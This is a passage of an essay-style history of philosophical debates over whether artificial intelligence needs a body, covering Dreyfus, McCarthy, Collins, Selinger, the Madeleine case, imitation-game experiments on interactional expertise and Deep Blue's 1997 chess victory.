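John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, had given the field the name "artificial intelligence". In 1958 he proposed that a program should store common sense as sentences of mathematical logic and do whatever it could prove would achieve its goal. In his example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program starts with facts such as these:

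- at(I, desk)
- at(desk, home)
- at(car, home)

One general rule is that if x is at y, and y is at z, then x is at z. The program derives that the man and the car are both at home. Another rule allows walking between any two things at home, so the first step is to walk to the car.

Dreyfus objected to McCarthy's use of the word "home", which treated being at home as a physical position. Rouse, in *Coping with Intentionality*, quotes Dreyfus's reply that a man can be at home while standing in his backyard, and can be inside a house he owns without being at home because he hasn't moved his furniture in. "Being at home is a human situation", Dreyfus wrote. Physical position is all that matters for a trip to the airport, but a program meant to have general common sense would also have to handle a guest being told to "make yourself at home".

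McCarthy answered the Dreyfus brothers in two short notes in the spring of 1986, a decade before his review. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) accepted that the common-sense knowledge problem was unsolved, but pointed out that this did not prove it unsolvable. He had always expected the work to be difficult. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, but formalised non-monotonic reasoning, one of the main tools for it, had appeared only in the late 1970s.

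In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when you add more. Common sense does not work like this. People told that Tweety is a bird will assume that Tweety flies, and they drop the assumption when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy's own method, called circumscription, handles the case with a rule of this form:

Bird(x) and not Abnormal(x) → Flies(x)

The program then assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. Given only the fact that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies. If we add that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins are abnormal in this respect, it withdraws the conclusion. Dreyfus had argued that nobody could list every circumstance that might matter. Default reasoning answers that complaint, because it lets a program act without going through the list.

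The Dreyfus brothers had suggested that children who play with water for years may build up a stock of typical cases, without any theory of liquids beyond those cases. McCarthy replied that it was unclear how "typical" differed from the generality one wants from a theory. The brothers also relied on an ability to recognise similarity but had not described it. McCarthy noted that this ability would have to match the parts of two situations as well as the wholes, so the hologram they had hinted at would be inadequate. Like Papert, he warned that people observe very little of what their own brains do.

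In the second note he welcomed the brothers as fellow theorists, since they were now proposing a mechanism. He thought it was a variant of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct by learned links between stimulus and response, and that any mechanism that worked would need to give much more weight to what was going on inside the system. He gave the example of Sherlock Holmes, who knows that the dog did not bark and that the horse trainer was its master, and infers that the trainer stole the horse. Logic is good at combining facts like these, which come from different sources, whereas the brothers described each skill as if people learned it separately.

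This was McCarthy's best point, and the brothers' account of expertise does little to answer it. People acquire skill slowly, through many cases, but they can use a single sentence, such as "the bridge is closed", at once to plan a drive, explain a friend's lateness or decide where to hold a picnic. McCarthy added that people communicate mainly in declarative sentences, and that this would have no use if the brothers' theory were right.

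In his 1996 review of Dreyfus, John McCarthy defended only the logical branch of symbolic AI. He asked how Dreyfus could know that the field had stopped making progress when Dreyfus did not claim to have read much of its recent literature. McCarthy had earlier responded to Dreyfus's 1972 claim that computers could not tolerate ambiguity. He thought the idea was poorly explained, but he held that such objections could help to identify problems, and that default reasoning could capture some forms of tolerance for ambiguity. A program can treat a term as having one meaning until this leads to a contradiction, and then split it into two meanings. For instance, a law against bribing an official seems clear until somebody offers money to a man he wrongly takes for an official. Brey reports that McCarthy was among the researchers who admitted that Dreyfus had influenced their work.

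Dreyfus did not think that better logic would be enough. In the 1992 introduction he had divided the common-sense problem into how to organise everyday knowledge so that one can draw inferences from it, how to represent skills as facts, and how to bring the relevant knowledge to bear in a given situation. Default reasoning mostly addresses the first of these, and it had trouble even there. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man called Fred. Assuming that as little changes as possible should lead to the conclusion that Fred dies. But the logic equally allows that the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, because both stories contain the same number of changes. Logicians found ways round this, but a method that failed on a three-step story was still far from handling Charniak's birthday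 party example. McCarthy was right that Dreyfus had not shown the problem to be insoluble, but the results McCarthy could point to were mostly solutions to very small puzzles.

### Was symbolic AI degenerating?

McCarthy was objecting to Dreyfus's 1992 description of symbolic AI as a "degenerating research program", a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. According to Lakatos, scientists work within programmes that have a hard core of assumptions they will not give up and a belt of other hypotheses they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if the adjustments yield new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures after the event. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that there was another planet. They looked for it and found Neptune, so the adjustment was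 progressive.

Dreyfus used the term more loosely than Lakatos. On his account, a research programme starts with impressive results in a limited area and expands to similar problems. If its methods then consistently fail on important phenomena, it stagnates, and researchers leave as soon as they have a better alternative. This fairly describes what happened between Winograd's blocks and Charniak's stories, but it leaves out Lakatos's test of new predictions.

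Strom and Darden (1996), in *Is artificial intelligence a degenerating program?*, examined Dreyfus's charge as a question in the philosophy of science. The answer depends largely on what one takes to be the programme's hard core. If it is Newell and Simon's hypothesis that symbol manipulation is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, then the success of neural networks counts against the programme. If it is only that computers can behave intelligently, then neural networks belong to the programme and their success is a sign of its health. Dreyfus said he was criticising the narrower programme, but a reader could easily take his book as a verdict on the whole field.

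Strom and Darden cite a 1980 paper by David Wilkins on a chess program called PARADISE. Most chess programs of the time examined huge numbers of positions. PARADISE used a large stock of rules about patterns on the board to form a plan, then checked the plan by examining tens or hundreds of positions, about as many as a human master would. Dreyfus had doubted that programs could pick out promising moves as people do, so this was progress on a problem he had identified himself. But Wilkins built the program for sharp middle-game positions that contained a winning combination, and chess had never been the hard case for Dreyfus, so its success is not evidence that programs could handle stories or conversation.

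Lakatos's stricter test favours Dreyfus on common sense. Lenat had made the new and risky prediction that a large enough store of facts would allow Cyc to learn by reading, and it did not come true. But Lakatos also held that researchers can reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, because it may recover. Dreyfus himself had described such a recovery in neural networks, which came back after most researchers had given up on them. So even if symbolic AI was degenerating in 1992, that would be little evidence of what it could eventually do, and no evidence of whether it needed a body.

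Dreyfus continued to argue that symbolic AI had failed. He titled a 1998 lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed* and the opening section of his 2007 essay on Heideggerian AI "Symbolic AI as a Degenerating Research Program".

### Koschmann and the dead horse

In 1992 Dreyfus also wrote that his book now offered "a view of a bygone period of history" instead of a position in a live debate. Timothy Koschmann, who worked on medical education at Southern Illinois University, titled his review "Of Hubert Dreyfus and Dead Horses". The title alludes to beating a dead horse, which raises the question of why anyone should keep criticizing symbolic AI if it was already dead.

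One good answer was that people were still using software built on its theory of the mind, some of it in classrooms. Koschmann's *Revisiting the Paradigms of Instructional Technology* lists intelligent tutoring systems as one of four paradigms in the use of computers for teaching. Dreyfus objected to these systems for reasons that did not depend on the outcome of the debate over general intelligence. According to Brey, he accepted programs that set exercises in spelling or algebra and marked the answers, but objected to those that try to explain what the student did wrong and decide what to teach next.

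He had two reasons. The first was that a rule-based tutor would hold advanced students back, because on the brothers' account of skill, people must stop relying on rules to become experts. The second was that a good physics teacher, for example, understands the naive ideas about nature that students bring to class and knows how to change them. A program that treats the student as a follower of rules cannot put itself in the place of someone with a body who lives in a human world.

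Only the second reason concerns bodies, and it proves less than Dreyfus wanted. Students' naive ideas are fairly predictable. Many believe that heavier things always fall faster, and a program could store this misconception and a good way to correct it without ever having dropped anything. Dreyfus's argument is stronger for a student whose confusion nobody has seen before, but human teachers often miss such confusions too, even though they have human bodies.

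### Concepts that come from the body

Another argument for embodiment became popular in the 1990s. If people form even their abstract concepts from bodily experience, then a machine without a body seems to lack the experience it would need to form them.

The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch made a version of this case in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They rejected the idea that a ready-made mind represents a ready-made world, and held that what a creature can perceive depends on how it senses and moves, a view they called "enaction". Colour was one of their main examples. Human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor and pigeons' eyes have at least four, so a pigeon's colours probably vary along a dimension that people's colours lack. They concluded that colours are neither simply out in the world nor invented by the brain.

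They also used an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and let them see only under controlled conditions. In each pair, one kitten walked in a harness and pulled the other in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the first controlled what it saw. When the researchers released them, the walkers behaved normally, but the riders bumped into things and fell over edges. This is good evidence that an animal learns to use its eyes by moving. However, it concerns the guidance of movement, and a further argument would be needed to show that concepts such as price also depend on bodily experience.

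In *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson tried to supply that argument. Johnson's work on metaphor had influenced the design of Cog, and Brey notes that Dreyfus cited Johnson's earlier work too. Lakoff and Johnson held that people understand most abstract things through metaphors that begin in childhood. One of these metaphors is that more is up, as when people say that prices rise or crime falls.

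Lakoff and Johnson traced the habit of thinking of quantity as height to early childhood. A small child sees juice rise in a glass as someone pours it, and a pile of blocks get taller as more are added. Height and quantity change together so regularly that the child does not at first tell them apart, and the parts of the brain that register each become connected. The connection remains after the child learns to distinguish them, and it lets adults reason about things that have no height. People know that something climbing can level off, peak or plunge, and they easily apply this to house prices. Lakoff and Johnson similarly traced speaking of affection as warmth to the experience of being held.

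This is a plausible account of why English speakers say that prices rise rather than go left. It fits Brey's claim that children's first words and numbers concern things they see and handle. But the origin of a concept does not determine who can learn it. People count in tens because they have ten fingers, yet a child born without fingers can still learn the decimal system, and a pocket calculator can use it.

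The same may be true of "up" for "more". To use this metaphor, a learner has to grasp that heights have an order, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C, and that larger quantities go with higher positions. Someone could work out both by reading thousands of sentences about rising and falling prices, with the figures alongside. They could also learn the inferences that carry over from height to quantity, since writers also mention that peaks come before declines.

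Lakoff and Johnson could reply that the body still matters after a concept has been learned. On their view, adults use the brain's systems for seeing and moving whenever they reason about abstract things. They may be right about people, but this would be a discovery about how human brains produce these inferences. Showing that nothing else could produce them would require separate evidence. A learner without a body is most likely to differ from people in handling new comparisons that depend on physical experience. Anyone who has ridden in a lift can tell that "prices shot up like a lift with a cut cable" is wrong, while a learner without a body would have to work this out from having read that lifts hang from their cables.

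In a 1996 paper on Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus distinguished several contributions that the body makes. People can see a chair as something to sit on because they get tired and their knees bend the right way, unlike a flamingo's. They must also have learned to sit, and have grown up where people use chairs, as people in traditional Japan did not. The last condition is cultural, and it is at least possible to learn about a culture by talking to its members.

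Of the people discussed here, Varela, Thompson and Rosch came closest to accepting the general claim, since they held that there is no cognition without sensing and acting. Haugeland accepted the human-likeness claim, and thought that human minds might be more closely bound up with body and world than other minds are. Lakoff and Johnson accepted both this claim and the acquisition claim, because on their account a child's concepts start from what the child sees and feels. Dreyfus also accepted both. Collins made the collective claim. McCarthy accepted none of the four. In notes for a review of Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence* (1986), he wrote that AI rests on the theory that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour, and he was happy to leave it to physiologists whether hormones play a part in human thought. Strom and Darden's question about research programmes and Koschmann's about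 dead horses do not require a position on any of the claims.

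## Madeleine and the debate between Dreyfus and Collins, 1991–2008

Lakoff and Johnson explained how people who see and handle things acquire concepts, but not whether someone who had done little of either could learn the same concepts from conversation. The most debated case was Madeleine J., a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in his 1985 book *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. Lenat took her as evidence that common sense does not require an ordinary body. Dreyfus disagreed. Collins agreed with Lenat that an ordinary body is not required, but he shared Dreyfus's skepticism about computers.

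### A woman who learned from books read aloud

Madeleine came to St Benedict's Hospital, near New York City, in 1980, in her sixtieth year. She had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, and her family had always looked after her at home. Sacks expected her mind to have hardly developed, but she was intelligent, well read and eloquent, as the palsy had barely affected her speech. He assumed she knew Braille, but she told him she could not read a word of it. She had always relied on recordings and on other people reading to her, and she called her hands "useless godforsaken lumps of dough", according to an extract on the website Book Excerptise.

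This surprised Sacks, because cerebral palsy does not usually ruin the hands. ACU's teaching blog, *the art of the matter*, says her hands did not work because she had never used them. At sixty she learned to use them, and for the first time she explored objects by touch and made things of her own. By then she had long been fluent, so she had not needed working hands to learn a language.

Madeleine's case became an argument about computers in GBH's *The Machine That Changed The World* (1992), a five-part American television series on the history of computing. If a woman who could not see, walk or use her hands had got her common sense from listening to books, the argument went, an intelligence does not need a body like other people's, and a program such as Cyc might also get common sense from sentences. The episode on AI cut between interviews with Lenat and Dreyfus, and Dreyfus admitted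 that he had come across as ill-informed.

Dreyfus replied in his 1992 introduction that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She was an expert at talking to and dealing with people. She had emotions and physical feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that could move around in the world, if only with help. He thought this allowed her to empathise with other people and to share, to some extent, their way of dealing with things. She might have learned common sense by imagining many situations and how they typically turn out, without storing facts of the kind that Lenat's team typed in. In Dreyfus's view, Lenat needed to prove that her body and imagination had contributed nothing, but had only assumed it.

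This is a good reply to Lenat, because someone who has both a body and books cannot show that the books were enough. It does not show that the body was necessary, but Dreyfus claimed only that it might have been. He also quoted Sacks's remark that Madeleine's imagination was full of other people's images, which reached her through language. If that is right, much of what she imagined came from talk, which helps Collins more than Dreyfus.

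In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), a history of their own ideas, Collins and Robert Evans, a sociologist who worked with him at Cardiff University, recall that Dreyfus and his fellow philosopher Evan Selinger also stressed Madeleine's sense of front and back. Brooks's robot Allen had a front and stopped when something was in the way, so this requirement alone is modest. Having feelings is a stronger requirement, since no machine of the time had anything like them, but Dreyfus did not explain which parts of Madeleine's common sense depended on them.

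Guo (2026) reports in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition* that Dreyfus also widened his idea of the body in a 2000 reply to Collins, so that equipment such as a wheelchair could extend a person's means of perceiving and acting. This fits his earlier example of the blind man's cane, but it makes the requirement for a body much harder to define, because it is unclear how much of the body equipment could replace.

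### What Collins thought Dreyfus had got wrong

Collins had been criticising AI on his own grounds since the 1980s. Guo describes three faults that Collins found in Dreyfus's book in his 1996 review, only one of which was about the body.

Collins objected to Dreyfus's division of knowledge into formal areas, where computers succeed, and informal ones, where they fail. He held that even arithmetic depends on agreement among the people who do it. When a calculator displays 0.999…, for example, its user automatically reads the answer as 1, because the user and the calculator's makers belong to a culture that has settled the matter. Collins therefore needed another explanation of why calculators work so well. In his 1990 book *Artificial Experts*, he argued that people sometimes choose to act like machines, doing a thing the same way whatever the circumstances, and that machines can take over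 such actions. On this view, the limit on computers depends on how a society does something and can move when its habits change. For example, a machine could write love letters if people came to be content with identical ones.

He also thought Dreyfus had judged the computer as if it stood alone, when its users contribute much of what makes it seem to work. The example was ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. One version, DOCTOR, played a psychotherapist well enough to start an argument about whether computers could replace real ones. Collins regarded it as little more than a toy. Its users supplied most of the sense in the conversation by reading meaning into replies that had very little. A machine can therefore seem intelligent because people interpret it generously, which is a reason to be cautious about informal reports that a program understands.

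The remaining fault started the long argument. Dreyfus held that people recognise a chair because they have bodies that sit down. Collins agreed that lions, whose knees bend differently and who do not write or give lectures, would have no word that meant what "chair" means to us. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Collins thought this was true because nearly all the lion's friends would have the bodies and interests of lions, not because of the lion's own body. A cub capable of conversation and raised among people would learn to recognise chairs and talk about them as people do, "in spite of its funny legs". Collins thought Dreyfus had confused what a community needs to develop a concept with what each member needs to learn it.

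Collins explained Madeleine in the same way. She had spent sixty years among people who see, walk and sit, and she had learned to talk as they do. The explanation is attractive because it does not treat her as a store of facts, as Lenat did, or attribute her understanding entirely to her sense of inside and outside. The talking lion is less convincing because Collins assumed that the cub had the capacity for conversation, and a follower of Dreyfus would say that this capacity depends on having the right sort of body.

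### Why the computers of the time still failed

Although Collins sided with Lenat about bodies, he thought Cyc would not understand anything, because nobody knew how to bring up a computer in a society. In his view, a language includes not only words and grammar but also a way of behaving towards other people, with many judgements that speakers make without being able to state the rules for them. People learn to make these judgements through socialisation, which means learning a community's ways of speaking and judging by taking part in it, and typing sentences into a database does not give a computer that experience.

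Collins's belief that people pass on skills through contact went back to a study he published in 1974, which found that only scientists who had significant social contact with successful builders of a new kind of laser were able to build one. Cardiff University's *Publications*, an annotated list from his research group, also describes a colleague who had enormous trouble building a second laser while his first was working on the other side of the laboratory. Both cases illustrate the limits of written instructions. But visitors to a laboratory also watch and handle things, so the lasers do not show what talk alone can do.

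In 1997 Collins proposed a version of the Turing test in which the judge asks a person and a machine to correct damaged printed texts. This is difficult because an editor has to decide, for instance, whether a misspelling is a slip or a joke. Collins thought the test was enough to expose a machine that nobody had socialised. Language models have since become very good at this kind of work.

### How much body does one speaker need?

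In 2000, in a volume of essays in Dreyfus's honour, Collins compared his social and minimal embodiment theses with a third, the individual embodiment thesis. Both sides accepted the social thesis, that a community's language depends on its members' bodies. The individual thesis is that each person who learns the language must also have that kind of body. Collins attributed this view to Dreyfus and rejected it in favour of the minimal thesis, that a learner needs only enough of a body to learn any language at all.

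The minimal thesis is less daring than it looks, because how far it departs from Dreyfus depends on how much of a body a person needs to learn a first language. If hearing, a voice and a brain are enough, Collins has nearly refuted Dreyfus. If learning a language also takes pointing, being held, feeling hungry and seeing what other people are looking at, then the minimal body is a large part of a human body and the two men hardly disagree. In a note to his 2008 reply to Selinger, Collins wrote that the key to the debate might be how much embodying is needed for embedding.

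### Talking like a physicist

From the mid-1990s Collins spent about ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space caused by violent events among the stars. He went to most of their conferences and wrote to them constantly. By the end of the 1990s he noticed that he could hold technical conversations with them, although he had never built apparatus, done calculations or helped to write a paper. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice that one cannot perform, acquired by talking with people who can. He and Evans first used the term in print in 2002. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), by Collins, was the first full discussion of the idea and connected it with the argument about Madeleine.

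An argument from 2000 shows what Collins meant by fluency. Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO, told him that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the level that the full instruments would need. Their four-kilometre arms would then improve the sensitivity by the necessary factor of a hundred. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement that would give the large instruments more light, and it had not. He then asked whether a new arrangement might bring new noise. Barish agreed that it might, but thought that dealing with it would be tedious work and not a fundamental obstacle. Collins had taken the doubt from a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, but he saw where it applied and found the question that would get an admission, which is hard to do by repeating phrases.

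Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, gave a good reason to think that the ability to understand a practice without doing it is common. A gravitational-wave physicist learns only one or two specialities, such as designing mirror suspensions, and has to work with people in all the others, knowing their jobs only from talking to them. Managers of large projects and scientists who review one another's papers are in a similar position. If understanding a practice always required doing it, these people could not coordinate their work. An outsider like Collins lacks only the one or two specialities that each insider has.

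Collins thought that people acquire this fluency by talking with specialists. In his view, people who only read the journals would misunderstand them, since they could not know, for example, that specialists ignore some papers that look just like the rest. He and Evans also suspected that someone's fluency would fade or become distorted without regular conversation of this kind.

In 2007 they stated the idea in its most extreme form, the strong interactional hypothesis. It holds that a person with the greatest possible interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Their example was a person, blind and in a wheelchair from birth, who could in principle understand tennis as well as a lifelong player by talking about it at great length with tennis players. The language of tennis would not exist if nobody played, but an individual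 member of the community can learn it without playing.

Collins and Evans called this a bold conjecture, a term from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought science progressed by proposing daring claims and trying to refute them. They conceded that it is very hard to refute. People who fail the test may not have had enough conversation, and those who pass may have learned something by other means.

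### The imitation games

To measure fluency, Collins and Evans used a test similar to the Turing test, but with people as both respondents, as Physics World's *spot the physicist* explains. A judge puts open-ended questions to two hidden respondents, one who has the ability in question and one who pretends to have it, and tries to tell from their answers which is which. Collins had been running such games since the late 1980s, when he tried and failed to show that women are better than men at catching men who pretend to be women. He and Evans later thought that the design had been too crude to detect the difference.

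They began to test interactional expertise in 2004 and published the first results, with Rodrigo Ribeiro and M. Hall, in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006). They predicted that pretenders would succeed if they had spent their lives in conversation with the people they were imitating, and fail otherwise. They tested this with colour blindness and with perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. From 2007 they also tested people who had lost their sight very early in life.

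| Pretender | Pretended to have | Contact with the group imitated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind people | Normal colour vision | Lifelong | Judges could not tell them from people who see colours |
| People without perfect pitch | Perfect pitch | Little | Judges could tell |
| Blind people | Sight | Lifelong | 86 per cent success |
| Sighted people | Blindness | Little | 13 per cent success |

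*What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes an interview in which Collins called the colour-blindness experiment the best known. The perfect-pitch experiment matters just as much, because it shows that the game was not too easy. The pretender lacks a perceptual ability in both cases, but colours come up in conversation every day, whereas few people have talked much with somebody who has perfect pitch. The colour-blindness result alone would be weak evidence about bodies, because most colour-blind people can see some colours.

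Blindness is a harder case, and Collins and Evans admit that they did not really believe their hypothesis when they began testing it. They were looking for the point at which it would fail, and were surprised not to find it. The gap between 86 and 13 per cent is very large for an experiment on small groups, but the pretenders might not account for all of it. If the judges belonged to the group that the pretender was imitating, blind judges had an advantage, because they knew a great deal about how sighted people imagine blindness. A sighted judge may never have wondered what a blind person would get wrong. Lifelong contact also explains that difference, so it does not undermine the theory of interactional expertise, but some of the blind people may have passed because nobody asked them a good enough question.

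Collins took the test himself, posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. A physicist in the field emailed the same seven technical questions to him and to another physicist, with a go-between handling all the messages to keep the identities hidden. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and the other two thought Collins's answers were the physicist's.

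None of the nine judges identified Collins, an impressive result for a sociologist. The organisers had made the test easier for him by banning mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. They also edited the answers to remove giveaways of style and told the judges to concentrate on the substance. Leaving out mathematics seems a large omission in a test of physics, though Collins argued in a separate paper that mathematics matters less than people suppose, after asking physicists how much of it they had followed in the last paper they read. Still, the test involved one man and seven questions, and he had in effect prepared for it for ten years.

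### Bodies and childhoods

Selinger compared the two positions in *The Necessity of Embodiment* (2003). Selinger and John Mix argued in *On interactional expertise* (2004) that Collins misunderstood embodiment and that his sociological outlook made the misunderstanding worse. They objected that he treated a body as the sum of its parts, as though one could take away the eyes and then the legs and see how much understanding was left.

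The fullest version of the debate was a four-part exchange between Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007). Selinger accepted that the imitation games were valuable evidence about language and knowledge, but denied that they showed what Collins wanted them to show. He argued that the body is important in learning a first language, and challenged Collins to show how an entity without a body could become fluent in any language. Everyone in the experiments, including Collins, was already a competent speaker who had grown up touching things, moving about and dealing with other people.

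A clean test of the minimal embodiment thesis would need somebody without this history. Selinger described one in which experimenters would keep a baby unconscious from birth, in a machine that cut off all sensation except what the thesis allows. Only Collins could speak to the child, and the thesis would be right if the child grew up to speak fluently. Selinger said nobody should ever do this.

The objection succeeds against the minimal embodiment thesis as Collins had defended it. The games show only that people who already have a language can learn the talk of a new field without practising it. But the objection does not show that Dreyfus was right. Nobody can remove the body from a human childhood, so no experiment on people can show that the body was necessary. A machine could provide a clean test without cruelty, since its builders can leave out the body from the start, but in 2007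 no machine could keep up a good conversation.

Collins accepted all of Selinger's claims and said his own argument had shown rather less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought. But he maintained that the body Selinger's argument requires is a "vestigial thing". He also thought philosophers had divided the world too simply into agents with bodies and things without them, and preferred to ask how the ability to become socialised declines, if it does, as the body becomes more minimal. Collins kept to this view in a later paper with almost the same title, *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2016), where he wrote that the idea of a socialised agent without a body leads to interesting questions, whereas a human with a body and no socialisation is "unimaginable".

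His question is better than the one it replaced, because researchers can study it by comparing people with different disabilities. But "vestigial" understates what Madeleine had. She could feel warm, cold, hungry, tired or comforted. If Lakoff and Johnson are right that people speak of affection as warmth because their parents held them, she could have learned that metaphor as everyone else does. But she had never seen juice rise in a glass, so she would have had to rely much more on what she heard to understand "prices are rising." Her fluency is therefore better evidence about the concepts people get from sight than about those they get from touch and comfort.

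Theresa Schilhab, another contributor to the debate, asked how anyone could understand hammering without having seen a hammer or felt one land on a thumb. In *Derived embodiment and imaginative capacities in interactional expertise*, she argued that learning and using language are closely tied to the real world, so even people who learn a subject through conversation rely on a "derived" form of embodiment. Her argument supports Selinger's point about childhood. It explains how Collins could understand physics talk without doing physics, but implies that he needed ordinary experience to do so.

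Ribeiro raised a more practical doubt. He studied three interpreters who had spent more than thirty years helping a Japanese steel company transfer its technology to a Brazilian one. They had to understand steelmaking, and they had learned about it by being around the people who did it, not just from conversation. Ribeiro concluded that this closeness makes interactional expertise easier to acquire. Collins and Evans replied to his later work that people who spend more time around a practice also hear more talk about it, so the talk alone might explain the benefit. That is possible, but neither he nor they had separated the effect of closeness from the effect of talk.

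### Surgeons and their cuts

Dreyfus, who wrote the third part of the 2007 exchange, agreed that both men had a point but still thought Collins overlooked how much a full understanding depends on bodily engagement. For example, he argued that someone who has mastered the way surgeons talk does not understand surgery without being able to "tell thousands of different cuts from each other" and judge which one is appropriate. Collins held instead that one can learn to speak fluently about surgery, including what all the cuts are for, without being able to tell them apart by looking.

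Dreyfus and Collins agreed about what the fluent talker could and could not do, and that he could not operate. Dreyfus counted the eye for cuts as part of understanding, while Collins measured understanding by conversation, so they disagreed partly about what the word means. But they also disagreed about whether the surgeon's eye ever affects what the surgeon says, which is a factual question. If a judge described an unusual wound, a surgeon might think of an answer that the talker had never heard from any surgeon. An imitation game could look for such cases, though it would need far more than seven questions.

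### Had Collins misread Dreyfus?

In 2008 Selinger charged Collins with misreading Dreyfus, saying that Dreyfus had never criticised all possible forms of AI. As Collins set out the argument, Dreyfus's philosophy shows that symbolic AI must fail because its computers have no bodies, but it cannot show that computers built on other principles would need them. Collins agreed that Dreyfus often wrote as though it could. He thought this mattered more than whether he himself had read Dreyfus correctly, since if Selinger was right, a great many other people had misread Dreyfus too. He said it would be nice if Dreyfus answered the question himself.

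Collins was right that Dreyfus's demand for a body went well beyond the programs of the 1970s, because Dreyfus did not confine it to symbolic AI. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother argued that neural networks would also require human needs and a human-like body, and his 2007 paper on Heideggerian AI required at least a simulated body very much like ours. But in both places he was writing about machines that would find the same things significant as people do, and he never showed that every possible intelligence must do so. Selinger was therefore right that Dreyfus had not ruled out all AI.

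### A limit on the strong hypothesis

In a note to their 2015 paper, Collins and Evans accepted that their boldest claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, needed modification because certain conditions that people are born with affect early brain development. The next year, Collins drew a comparison with feral children, who grow up without human company and can never learn to speak fluently because the relevant part of the brain did not develop in infancy. Similarly, he argued, a person with severe limitations from birth might be unable to understand some aspects of tennis, however much they talked about it. He suggested restricting the claim to people whose limitations began early in life rather than at birth.

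Feral children are an odd example because they have ordinary bodies and missed out on talk. They come close to the human with a body but no socialisation whom Collins had found unimaginable. Their cases show that a brain must have some experiences early enough, but not that bodily movement is one of them. The restriction also awkwardly excludes Madeleine, who was blind and disabled from birth but became fluent.

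## What machines without human bodies went on to do, 1997–2026

Dreyfus and Collins both expected a machine's lack of understanding to show up as failure at particular tasks, so later events are a fair test of their arguments. The optimists had also made forecasts. Dreyfus collected several of them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), his report for RAND, and compared them with the meagre results of the time. The table includes some of Dreyfus's own forecasts.

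| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion by 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will find and prove an important new theorem by 1967 | True, but decades late |
| Herbert Gelernter, 1960 | Machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963 | True, but decades late |
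| Simon, 1965 | Machines will do any work a man can do by 1985 | Still false, above all for manual work |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Significant progress on problems like chess needs an entirely different sort of computer | False |
| Dreyfus, 1972 | Further progress towards a machine that takes dictation is unlikely | False |
| Dreyfus, 1997 | A robot programmed with symbolic rules won't understand natural language | No such robot has |

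### Chess

People still disagree about what Dreyfus predicted. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, writes that Dreyfus became notorious for predicting, wrongly, that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, found no such prediction in the record. Newspapers had even reported him as saying that no computer could beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams trace that claim to a sentence in the RAND report about an October 1960 game in which a ten-year-old novice beat a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw in 35 moves.

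Dreyfus had claimed more in 1965 than he later remembered. His table that year listed chess among the "uncomputable games". He argued that programs would have to ignore some lines of play to save time, so "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He added that for chess this was only a practical objection, because in principle a machine could work through every line. In the summary, however, he wrongly predicted that digital computers would not bring significant developments in two of his four areas, including the one with chess in it, and that these would have to wait for a new sort of computer whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

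Many experts had been just as doubtful for much longer. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human chess player. McDermott admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that he had told his students in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. Grandmaster Yasser Seirawan wrote in *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997) that he had expected Kasparov to win easily.

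In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second, far too few to play chess out to the end, because there are at least 10^120 possible games. So it looked some way ahead, concentrated on forceful moves, and gave each resulting position a score. Collins thinks Dreyfus was less wrong than he seems, because nobody knew that searching only a little deeper than earlier programs would be enough to beat everyone.

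Deep Blue also stored 700,000 games by grandmasters. When a position matched one in a stored game, the program checked which move the master had played, how strong the players were and who won, and it gave successful moves a bonus. Sometimes it played such a move without calculating. Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus overlooked this way of using a master's know-how. He assumed that programmers could use it only by getting the master to state it as rules, whereas IBM's engineers used a record of what masters had done. The criticism is fair, though later programs did not need the masters' games. Collins describes neural networks that learned chess in a day or two by playing millions of games against themselves, and could then beat anyone.

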